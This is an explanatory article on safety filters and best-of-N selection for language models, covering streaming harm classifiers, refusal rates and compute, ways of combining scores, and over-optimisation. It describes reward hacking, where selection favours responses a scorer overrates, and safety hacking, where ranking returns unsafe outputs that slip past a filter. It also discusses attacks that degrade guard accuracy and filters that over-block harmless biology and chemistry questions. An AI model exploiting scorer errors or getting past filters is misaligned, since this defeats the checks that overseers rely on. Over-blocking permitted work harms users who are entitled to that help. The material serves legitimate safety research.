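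In its tests, the average response had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. At 50 tokens per second, the first and third arrangements both finish in about 3.24 seconds, and the second finishes in 3.78. But with a check at the end, the user sees nothing until the whole response has been checked, while the other two can show the first chunk after 0.24 seconds.

Checking every token leaves the filter even less time. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) divides the filter's time per decision by the generator's time per token. If this ratio is below 1, the filter decides before the next token arrives. The paper's two test generators took 9.8 and 99.2 milliseconds per token, so a filter that needed 36 milliseconds per decision would keep up with the slower one, but the faster one would write about three more tokens before each decision.

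The response filter that Sharma and colleagues built predicts after each token whether the full response will be harmful. The system stops generating once the score crosses a threshold, but the user may already have read part of the response by then. During testing, a bug in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged a response, which shows why teams need to test the whole system as well as the classifier.

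A filter that judges every token also has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each token of a safe 500-token response had an independent 0.01% chance of triggering it, the filter would stop about 5% of safe responses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the successor to the work by Sharma and colleagues, reduces this problem by averaging the scores of 16 consecutive tokens during training, so that one odd token has little effect. The base version of *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) instead blocks a response if one token has a harm score of at least 0.91, or if three in a row score at least 0.86.

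Training such a filter is difficult because the label covers a whole conversation. Suppose two responses start with the same harmless paragraph and only one becomes dangerous later. The ordinary loss pushes the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave more weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. The filter can then give the opening a low score without much penalty, as long as it gives the dangerous part a high one.

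Current open guards that work this way are useful but far from reliable. The released version of *HaloGuard 2.0*, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 83.3% on six sets of English responses, with more misses than false alarms. People who try to evade a filter will find more of its misses than ordinary users. *TRACE* (2026) reports that one kind of attack reduced the F1 of two leading guards on responses to 35.2% and 29.9%.

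### False refusals and added compute

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how a deployed filter affects refusals and running costs, though it made the measurements itself. The first version that Sharma and colleagues tested covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and would have refused about 44% of the traffic on the company's chatbot. An improved version with the same scope would have refused about 1.74%. A version limited to chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. It increased the share of jailbreak attempts blocked in an automated test from 14% to over 95%.

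The 0.38-point increase comes from about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be 50% smaller or larger. It is also an average over people who mostly weren't asking about chemistry. Sharma and colleagues report that false alarms rose more noticeably on chemistry-related questions, so a filter that most people hardly notice can still be a nuisance to chemists.

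Cunningham and colleagues reduced computation by running a small filter on every conversation and a larger one only on the conversations the first flags. The first filter only has to avoid missing unsafe conversations, because its false alarms lead to a second check instead of a refusal. In one version, the first filter used a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of conversations, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to check every conversation with the second filter.

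The final version replaced the first filter with a probe, a weighted sum of numbers the generator already computes while writing. Like LaMDA's self-scoring, the probe adds almost no computation. It sent 5.5% of conversations to the second filter, so computation fell to about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier total. For those conversations, the system combined the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the second filter at 0.45. This also improved accuracy, probably because their scores were less alike than those of two separate classifiers, so one could catch some of the other's misses.

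| System | Relative compute | Serious failures per million test queries | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of filters | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads prompt and response together | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two filters in sequence | 27.8% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then filter | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and well supported. If the older pair increased the computation needed to run the model by about a quarter, as Sharma and colleagues found for theirs, the final system increases it by around 1%. The evidence on safety is thinner, because the last three rows are based on two, five and one failures respectively. The final system's 0.05% refusal rate is more fairly compared with the 0.073% in the table than with the earlier 0.38% that Cunningham and colleagues use. Two of their other systems refused less than the final one. Refusals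 in real traffic include correct ones, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of conversations that the filter wrongly refused.

Anthropic has accepted far more false alarms where it considers a miss catastrophic. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including many that were very likely harmless. It later rewrote the rules defining harmful and harmless content, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Retraining can reduce false alarms without adding misses, which moving the threshold can't do. Anthropic reports that the new classifier still generally triggered on dangerous content but gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from better accuracy and how much from greater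 leniency.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, defends the broad filter. It estimates that about 5% of a typical user's queries fall back to the weaker model, and argues that the realistic alternative was using that model for every query. Anthropic similarly says that waiting for a better filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This argument is persuasive for people who rarely ask about blocked subjects, but much less so for professional biologists. Anthropic says the model isn't yet usable for them, because the filter still blocks work such as virology and toxicology. The company has started to offer them vetted access to models with more permissive filters, so the threshold depends partly on the user.

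## Ranking the remaining candidates

Several candidates usually pass the safety filter, but the system can return only one. Each candidate has more than one score, so the designer needs a rule for combining the scores into a single number. LaMDA's developers added the scores and Sparrow's multiplied them. The choice affects how far a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on another.

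### LaMDA's weighted sum

Thoppilan and colleagues ranked the candidates that passed the filter by:

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Each P is the scorer's probability that crowdworkers would give the reply that label, so the total runs from 0 to 5. A fall of 0.1 in sensibleness lowers the total as much as a fall of 0.3 in specificity, whatever the starting scores. The sum doesn't include safety, so safety doesn't affect the ranking of candidates that pass the filter.

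The only reason the developers give for the triple weight is that it worked well for all their measures. If the probabilities are well calibrated, the sum is the average number of points a reply would earn, with three points for being sensible and one each for being specific and interesting. Because LaMDA's labels build on one another, the only possible totals are 0, 3, 4 and 5.

A dull reply that is certain to be sensible earns three points. A risky reply earns five if it turns out fascinating and none if it turns out nonsensical, so it ranks higher only if its chance of success is above 60%. With equal weights, the dull reply would earn one point and a successful risky one three, so the risky reply would need only a chance above one third.

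### Sparrow's product

Glaese and colleagues had to combine a preference score, which can be any number, with 23 probabilities that a response follows a rule. They used this formula:

score = e^r / (e^r + e^a) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here r is the response's preference score, a is the average preference score on a validation set, and pᵢ is the predicted probability that the response follows rule i. The fraction maps the preference score to a value between 0 and 1. It has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, so it estimates how often people would prefer this response to one with an average score. A response with an average score gets 0.50, one a point higher gets 0.73, and one three points higher gets 0.95. Further increases add little, so an extremely high preference score can't outweigh the rule probabilities.

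The rest of the formula is the geometric mean of the rule probabilities. Because the two parts are multiplied, halving one cancels out doubling the other. A response with no chance of following one of the rules would score zero, however much people liked it.

A scorer rarely gives a probability of exactly zero, and the nth root softens the penalty a lot. Suppose one response has a 99% chance of following each of the 23 rules, and a second has the same chance for 22 of them but only a 1% chance of following the last. Their geometric means are 0.99 and 0.81. If the first response's preference score is average and the second's is half a point above average, the first totals 0.495 and the second 0.505, so the system returns the second response, which almost certainly breaks a rule.

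Dropping the root would prevent this, since the products would be 0.79 and 0.008. But a response with a 95% chance of following each rule would then score only 0.31, because small doubts compound. Using the lowest of the 23 probabilities would avoid both problems, although one mistaken rule score could then give a good response a low score. Another solution is to filter by rule before ranking, as LaMDA did with its single safety score.

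When Glaese and colleagues used the same scorers to train Sparrow, they added the preference score to the average rule score instead. Because the two scores had different ranges, they first rescaled each using its running mean and standard deviation. Without rescaling, the score that varies more has more influence on the total.

### Four candidates and three winners

Here are four invented candidates with LaMDA's four scores, the weighted sum, and that sum multiplied by the safety score:

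| Candidate | Safe | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Sum | Sum × safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.25 | 3.22 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 3.75 | 3.64 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 4.10 | 3.69 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 4.55 | 2.73 |

Without a filter, D ranks first despite a 40% chance of being unsafe. With a safety threshold of 0.8, C ranks first, and with a threshold of 0.95, B does. The weights matter much less here. Equal weights give the same order, and with the threshold at 0.8, C stays first until the weight on sensibleness rises above about 8.7.

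(C and D have higher scores for specificity than for sensibleness, which LaMDA's labelling rules make impossible for the labels themselves. A scorer that predicts each rating separately can still produce such scores, but at least one of the two must be wrong.)

Multiplying the sum by the safety score selects C without a threshold. If safety and quality are independent, the result is the expected quality when an unsafe response counts as zero. But a nonsensical reply also scores zero, so this rule treats a dangerous answer as no worse than a useless one. C scores only 0.05 points higher than B and has a 10% chance of being unsafe, compared with 3% for B. If an unsafe response counted as minus 0.75 points or worse, B would score higher. A designer who considers unsafe answers harmful would therefore probably prefer B.

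The designer could also add safety to the sum with its own weight. D would win with a weight below 1.5, C between 1.5 and 5, B between 5 and 25, and A above 25. But a weight chosen on one set of candidates doesn't guarantee a minimum level of safety for the next set. With a weight of 3, for example, a candidate with perfect quality scores and a 35% chance of being unsafe would beat C.

Sparrow's geometric mean would penalize a low safety score even less. If the safety score were one of 23 rule scores and the other 22 were perfect, multiplying the quality sum by the mean would give D a score of 4.45 and C a score of 4.08. Candidates may therefore still need to be filtered before they are ranked by a product that includes a safety score.

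### What more candidates buy

If each draw has probability p of being good, the chance that at least one of N candidates is good is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 5%, the chance of at least one good candidate is 56% among 16 candidates and 96% among 64. With p = 1%, the chance is only 15% among 16 candidates, and the system needs 230 to reach 90%.

As with the filter's rejection rate, an average p doesn't show how p differs between prompts. If p is 10% for half the prompts and zero for the rest, 16 draws produce a good response for only 41% of prompts, and more draws can't raise this above 50%.

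The system also has to pick out a good response from the candidates. To estimate how much models could improve, Microsoft Research made N independent calls to each model and compared the average result with the majority vote, the best of N and the worst of N. The difference between the average and the best of N is the most any ranking rule could improve on the average.

### How often the best of N wins

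A common way to measure best-of-N is to ask how often its choice beats a single draw from the same generator. If the same scorer judges the contest and there are no ties, the answer doesn't depend on the prompt, the generator or the scorer. Imagine drawing N + 1 responses, giving N to the best-of-N system and leaving one as the single draw. Each response is equally likely to have the highest score, so the single draw has it with probability 1/(N + 1). The best-of-N system wins the rest of the time:

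win rate = N / (N + 1)

The best of N independently sampled outputs beats another random sample with probability N/(N + 1), which is 80% for N = 4, 94% for N = 16 and 98% for N = 64. After filtering, N is the number of surviving candidates. If two survive, the better one beats another random output that passes the filter only 67% of the time.

This win rate measures how strongly the system selects on the score, which may differ from true quality, so a high rate doesn't show that users get better answers. A scorer that scored responses at random would also reach 94% with 16 candidates, but people would prefer its choices to single draws only half the time.

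*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that ties can only lower this win rate. In its simplest example, a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The single draw is the better answer half the time, and best-of-N can then at best tie with it, however large N is. Counting ties as half a win, the win rate can't exceed 75%.

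### How far selection moves the responses

KL divergence measures how far the returned responses have moved from what the generator would normally write. For each possible response, it compares the probability that the system returns it with the probability that the generator writes it. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the returned responses. For best-of-N, the usual formula, with natural logarithms, is:

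KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula can be derived from each response's percentile u, the share of the generator's responses that score no higher. A single draw is equally likely to fall at any percentile from 0 to 1, so its density is 1. All N draws fall at or below u with probability uᴺ, so the highest draw has density N × uᴺ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average, over the highest draw, of the log of the ratio of these densities, which is log N + (N − 1) × log u. The average of log u for the highest draw is −1/N, which gives the formula.

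| Candidates | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98% | 3.17 |
| 256 | 99.6% | 4.55 |

The divergence from the generator keeps growing after the win rate has almost stopped rising. This growth matters because staying close to the generator helps preserve abilities that the scorer doesn't measure. Filtering also adds to the divergence. If only a tenth of the possible responses to a prompt pass the filter, it adds log 10, or about 2.3, which is more than best-of-16 adds on its own.

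The formula assumes no ties and practically no chance of drawing the same response twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound, although many earlier papers treated it as exact. In their example with two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, while the formula gives 1.84 at N = 16 and grows without limit. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. With 16 candidates and δ = 0.01%, the error is less than 0.05.

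Long answers usually meet this condition, but short factual ones often don't. Beirami and colleagues tested questions such as "What is the capital of France?" on Google's Gemma 9B IT model and found a clear gap even at around N = 20. Published comparisons that use the formula therefore tend to overstate how far best-of-N moves responses from the generator's own.

### Variety among the candidates

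A ranking needs candidates that differ. Raising the temperature makes them differ more, but it also makes mistakes more likely.

Suppose a good answer depends on one unusual word, which the model picks with probability 5% at T = 1 in preference to an obvious but wrong one. The answer also contains 50 other words, each with a 1% chance of a fatal slip:

| Temperature | Chance of the unusual word | Chance of no slips | Chance that 16 draws include a good answer |
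|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28% | 99% | 4% |
| 1 | 5% | 61% | 39% |
| 2 | 19% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

At T = 0.5, nearly all the candidates contain the same wrong word. At T = 2, many contain the unusual word but have errors elsewhere. The best temperature is somewhere in between and depends on the prompt, so a team has to find it by testing whole sets of candidates. It is likely to be higher when sampling many candidates than when sampling one, because ranking can only filter out mistakes when there are several candidates to compare.

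Sparrow's candidates also differ in the information they draw on. In the reranking@8 system, the model writes four replies without looking anything up. It also writes two search queries, retrieves two results for each, and writes one reply from each result. The scorers then rank all eight replies, so choosing the top one also determines whether the user gets evidence from the web, which is useful for a question about the Earth's radius but not for "How are you?"

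This kind of variety can help correct errors that changing the temperature can't. For example, a search result could correct a wrong date that the model would repeat in every sample drawn without search. Search results can also introduce errors, and Glaese and colleagues suspect that convincing search results contributed to some of Sparrow's medical advice and stereotypes.

### Time and computation

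Drawing 16 responses can take less than 16 times the computation of drawing one, because the responses can share the processing of the conversation. With a 1,000-token conversation and 50-token responses, drawing one response means processing 1,050 tokens and drawing 16 means processing 1,800, about 1.7 times as many. With 5,000-token responses, the totals are 6,000 and 81,000, or 13.5 times as many. These ratios understate the added work for short responses, since a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time.

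The system can write the candidates in parallel, but the ranking has to wait for the slowest. If each takes between two and six seconds, with every time in that range equally likely, a single response takes four seconds on average and the slowest of 16 takes 5.8.

Stopping at the first candidate whose score reaches a threshold saves draws. If a share w of the generator's responses reach the threshold, this takes 1/w draws on average. Beirami and colleagues show that it wins against a single draw 1 − w/2 of the time, with a KL divergence of log(1/w). Here are two settings next to best-of-16:

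| Method | Average draws | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 16 | 94% | 1.84 |
| Stop at the top 16% | 6.3 | 92% | 1.84 |
| Stop at the top 6.25% | 16 | 97% | 2.77 |

Best-of-16 has a slightly higher win rate than a threshold with the same divergence, but takes about two and a half times as many draws. A threshold with the same average number of draws has a higher win rate than best-of-16, but moves the responses further from the generator's own. Its running time is less predictable, since about one prompt in 20 needs more than 46 draws when w = 6.25%. A fixed threshold also gives a different w for each prompt.

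A system can also save computation by dropping weak candidates before they are complete. Beirami and colleagues mention one such method, speculative rejection, a faster form of best-of-N that Sun and others published in 2024. Suppose a system starts 16 responses of 200 tokens each, keeps the best eight after 50 tokens and the best four after 100. It generates 1,600 tokens instead of 3,200, but it may discard a good answer whose opening scores poorly. If the candidate that would have finished best has a 90% chance of surviving each cut, the system discards it 19% of the time. A scorer trained only on finished responses may also be inaccurate on partial ones, so the team should test it on them.

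In blockwise best-of-N, the system writes several versions of the next part of a response, keeps the best and continues from there. Suppose a response has four paragraphs, each with an independent 50% chance of being good. If the system writes four complete responses, there is only a 23% chance that at least one has four good paragraphs. If it instead writes four versions of each paragraph in turn, and the scorer always recognises a good one, the chance that all four paragraphs of the finished response are good rises to 77%, for the same amount of generated text.

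Real paragraphs depend on one another, so the gain will usually be smaller than in this example. Beirami and colleagues report that blockwise selection can generally match ordinary best-of-N's tradeoff between score and divergence with about a tenth as many candidates. But the system has to stop to score the candidates after every block, and it can't go back if a promising opening leads to a bad answer.

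### Choosing among parallel attempts since 2025

Liu, Shi and Sun note that developers can add best-of-N to almost any model, including one already trained on human preferences. AI companies have used it mainly to raise scores on difficult problems with checkable answers. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) describes having Claude 3.7 Sonnet work through each question several times in parallel and using a learned scoring model to choose an answer. Using as much computation as 256 attempts per question, the model scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

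More attempts also kept improving the scoring model's results after majority voting had stopped improving. More votes don't help when the model's most common answer is wrong, but a scorer can still pick a correct answer that appears only a few times. Anthropic said at the time that the deployed model did not offer this method.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*, from May 2025, describes a procedure for coding that closely resembles LaMDA's. It was used on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that the model has to fix by writing patches. The system made several attempts in parallel and discarded patches that failed the project's visible regression tests, which check that existing features still work. An internal scoring model then chose among the rest. The filter was a set of programs rather than a learned score. A patch could pass it without fixing the problem, so the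 system still needed the scoring model.

| Model | Ordinary score | With parallel attempts and selection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82% |

For the two Claude 4 models, the procedure solved the equivalent of about a quarter of the problems that ordinary attempts missed. It's unclear how much of this gain came from the scorer, because the regression tests also removed bad patches and Anthropic mentions other added complexity. The third row is for a model released in September 2025, whose ordinary score Anthropic averaged over ten trials. R&D World attributes the 82% to the same combination of parallel attempts, regression tests and a scoring model.

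The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab built a coding system that generates ten candidate edits for each problem, each with a model-written test. The system runs these tests on the edits and keeps the three edits that pass the most. It saves effort by using a more elaborate selection step on only those three. Model-written tests can be wrong, so ranking edits by the number of tests they pass is safer than discarding every edit that fails one.

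Newer models have since beaten these selected results with ordinary attempts. According to *SWE-bench*, a third-party reference page, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified in 2026, averaged over five trials with default sampling. This average estimates how well one attempt does, not the best of five.

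## How selection exploits errors in the score

A scorer can be right on average and still overrate most of the responses it picks. If it overrates half the candidates and underrates the other half, the overrated ones are more likely to score highest and be shown to users. This happens even though the generator writes every candidate without any information about the scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value.

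The bias grows with the number of candidates, because the largest of many errors is usually bigger than the largest of a few. With the mildest kind of error, responses still improve, but less than their scores suggest. With worse kinds, true quality stops improving or falls while the score keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

### When half the score is error

In the simplest case, a candidate's score is its true quality plus an error, where quality and error are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their variances add to 2, so the score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of 16 candidates has an expected score of 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50.

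Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a formula for how much of a score is quality. With both means at zero, it is:

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Here the two variances are equal, so the winner's score of 2.50 consists of 1.25 points of quality and 1.25 points of error.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | True quality with a perfect scorer |
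|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.83 |

The scorer achieves 71% of the possible improvement, regardless of the number of candidates. If the standard deviation of the errors were twice that of quality, quality would account for only a fifth of the winner's score, and best-of-16 would raise quality by 0.79 instead of 1.25.

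This case explains why quality falls short of the score, but not why quality would decline. Quality is always the same fraction of the score, so it rises whenever the score does. Drawing more candidates wastes computation but never lowers the expected quality of the response.

The shortfall still misleads anyone who evaluates a system with the scorer that chose its responses. For example, a machine translation team might use a learned metric, a model trained to predict human ratings, to pick the best of 16 translations and then report the improvement on that metric. If half the variation in the metric were error, as in the table, the reported improvement would be twice the real one. A second metric would help only if its errors were different, and two metrics trained on the same ratings probably share some errors.

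### Errors that favour bad responses

Quality falls only if bad responses are unusually common among the highest scores. Suppose that 99% of candidates behave as in the simple case, and the other 1% have a flaw that raises their score, such as a confidently worded invention. These flawed responses have a true quality of −3 and a score of 10. Almost no ordinary response scores that high, so a flawed response is almost always selected if the candidates include one.

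| Candidates | Chance that the winner is flawed | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.79 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 8% | 2.63 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 15% | 3.61 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 47% | 6.49 | −0.55 |

In the table, the score keeps rising with the number of candidates, but quality peaks at around eight. With 64 candidates, quality is lower than with a single draw. A test on random pairs of responses would hardly reveal the problem, because only 2% of the pairs would include a flawed response.

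Gao and colleagues think that errors like this cause most of the decline in their experiments. They give the example of training data in which longer answers are always better. A reward model could learn to favour length, and keep doing so for answers longer than any it was trained on, where extra length stops helping.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as the number of candidates N grows, the average true quality of the selected response either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose that quality is 0 for responses in the bottom half of the score ranking, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. The selected response's average quality is then 0.49 with one candidate, 0.92 with eight, 0.10 with 1,000 and nearly 1 with 100,000, so it changes direction twice. The theorem's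 conclusion does hold if average quality rises with the score up to some point and then falls, which may be the usual pattern. The conclusion is useful in that case because a single peak is easy to find.

### Errors with heavy tails

Selection can also fail when errors are independent of quality, if a few of them are very large. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Extreme values are then still rare, but much more common than under a normal distribution.

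Suppose a response has a score of 20, which is the sum of its quality and an error. If both are normal with a standard deviation of 1, each is probably about 10, because one value of 20 is far less likely than two values of 10. If the errors instead have a heavy tail, in which an error of 20 is only 16 times rarer than an error of 10, the response is almost certainly an ordinary one with an error of about 20, because a quality of 10 is still extremely rare.

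Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that heavy-tailed errors can remove the whole benefit of selection. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They consider a system that accepts any response with a score above a threshold t. As t rises, the average quality of accepted responses returns to that of a random draw, under four conditions:

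- Quality and error are independent.
- Quality has a finite mean.
- The errors are subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. The sum of two independent errors exceeds a very high value about twice as often as a single error does, because such a sum nearly always comes from one huge error.
- Quality has a much lighter tail than the error. For some p greater than 1, tᵖ × P(quality > t) / P(error > t) approaches zero as t grows.

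The theorem applies directly to a system that stops at the first candidate that scores above a threshold. Best-of-N should behave similarly, because the score needed to win rises with N. Quality falls back to where it started but no further, unlike in the example with flawed responses.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result for errors with very light tails, such as normally distributed errors. If these errors are independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit as the threshold rises.

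Independence between error and quality is essential here. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The scorer makes no errors on responses with a quality below −1 or above 1, but its errors on the mediocre ones in between are normal with a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses. As the score threshold rises, the average quality of the responses that reach it approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because a response near the top of the mediocre range needs a slightly smaller error to reach the threshold. The example still supports their argument, since quality stops improving even though much better responses exist and the scorer makes no errors on them.

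Heavy tails don't seem to explain the problems of current reward models, though the evidence is limited. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores were approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with extremely high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses. These tests measured the whole score rather than the error, and covered only one small and one medium-sized reward model. If errors have light tails, a decline in quality suggests that the errors depend on quality, which is how Kwa and colleagues explain the results of Gao and colleagues.

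### Experiments with a model in place of people

Measuring over-optimisation takes human ratings of many responses at many values of N, which is expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then used the small models to choose among responses from a generator with 1.2 billion parameters, and scored the chosen responses with the gold model.

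The gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-N, a simple curve fitted the results:

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

R is the improvement in gold score over a single draw, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which increases with N. The number α describes how quickly selection helps at first, and β describes how quickly errors reduce the benefit. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the improvement is α²/4β. For example, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the largest improvement would be 1.25, at a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 candidates. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it also fit when they tested it with up to 60,000.

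With larger reward models, the gold score peaked higher and declined more slowly. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger generator, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from selection because its responses were already better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, a small reward model gave its highest score, 0.23, to "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100 candidates, the highest score was 0.90, for an answer about a tornado that the gold model scored at −0.34. With 30,000, it was 0.95, for an answer about potholes that the gold model scored at 0.55. The gold model therefore scored the pothole answer above "A sponge", though most people would surely disagree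 with that ranking.

The main weakness of the design is that the gold model makes mistakes too, and the small models learned from its labels. The experiment measures how far the small models departed from the gold model, but selection may also favour responses that the gold model overrates, which the experiment can't detect. In open conversation, quality as judged by people could therefore peak earlier than the gold score did.

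Later experiments with the same design found similar patterns. Khalaf and colleagues used a gold model trained on human preferences and small reward models with 44 million parameters, some of which were trained on data with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. They tested the reward models on 800 prompts, with 12,600 responses per prompt. In some runs, gold scores rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew.

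Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak depends on the amount of training data. They first derived a limit for a simplified model in which quality is normal with standard deviation σ:

improvement ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. So too little selection or too little data can limit the improvement. For best-of-16, K is 1.84, so with σ = 1 and plenty of data, the limit is 1.92, only slightly above the 1.77 that a perfect scorer achieves.

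To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. The reward models then chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The peak improvement grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, as the theory predicts. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slowdown. If √(log M) is right, repeating the improvement gained by going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. Making selection among thousands of candidates safe by adding more data of the same kind would therefore be very expensive. The researchers leave tests with human preferences to future work.

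### Experiments with correct answers

Maths problems let researchers check the chosen responses without a gold model. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 512 responses from each of three generators to each of 1,319 grade-school maths problems, then used a public reward model to choose among them. As N increased, the average score of the chosen response rose, while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. So the decline in the earlier experiments does not come only from using one model to judge another.

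Another problem is that a generator may produce a correct answer that the scorer fails to pick. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters write 10,000 solutions to each of 128 harder maths problems. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples, and compared it with the accuracy of selection by majority vote or reward model:

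| Samples per problem | Coverage | Accuracy in the selection method's best result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.9% | 40.50% |
| 10,000 | 98.44% | 41.41% |

The extra 9,900 samples raised coverage by over 15 percentage points but accuracy by less than one. On problems solved only with a large sample, correct answers are too rare to win a majority vote. A reward model has to score one correct solution above thousands of wrong ones, some of which it will overrate.

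Coverage probably exaggerates how much better selection could be, because a sample counts as correct if its final answer is right, even if the reasoning is wrong. Brown and colleagues tested a tiny model that solved 0.27% of math problems on a single attempt. With 10,000 attempts, its coverage was 57%, but many of these successes may have been lucky guesses. Coverage is more meaningful for programming tasks, where tests can identify the successful attempts. On a set of real software problems, it rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

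*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the accuracy of a majority vote converges to a limit as the number of samples grows, whether or not the votes are weighted by a reward model's scores. If the reward model gives correct solutions higher scores on average, the weighted vote has a higher limit than the unweighted vote. But that limit depends on the generator and the reward model, so extra samples can't raise it.

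A better scorer can keep improving results over a larger number of samples, as Anthropic's did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The figures from Brown and colleagues are therefore specific to the scorers and generator they used at the time, and don't set a fixed limit on learned selection.

In open conversation, a system rarely needs thousands of samples to get a good reply, but a decline in quality is harder to notice because there is no answer key.

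None of these experiments asked people to judge the chosen responses. The closest evidence from conversation is that people rated Meena's responses as less sensible when the most likely response was chosen from 400 candidates instead of 20. People can therefore notice the effect of selecting too strongly on a poor score. But likelihood is a much cruder score than a learned one, so this result doesn't show when selecting with a modern reward model would start to do harm.

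### Errors in the filter and the ranking together

When a system filters before it ranks, the ranking may favour unsafe responses that the filter missed, and drawing more candidates can make this worse. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, prove that if unsafe responses that pass the filter are sufficiently more common than safe ones among the very highest quality scores, the chance of returning an unsafe response approaches 100% as N grows. This can happen even with a very accurate filter. For example, if only 0.1% of candidates are unsafe and pass the filter, but these outrank every safe candidate, drawing 3,000 candidates returns an unsafe response 95% of the time.

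One experiment tested a real pipeline on 714 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. A Qwen model generated 256 responses to each prompt, Llama Guard 3 filtered them with a threshold of 0.95, and one of two reward models ranked those that passed. A separate classifier classified the returned response as safe or unsafe.

| | Beaver reward model | Skywork reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses returned, N = 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
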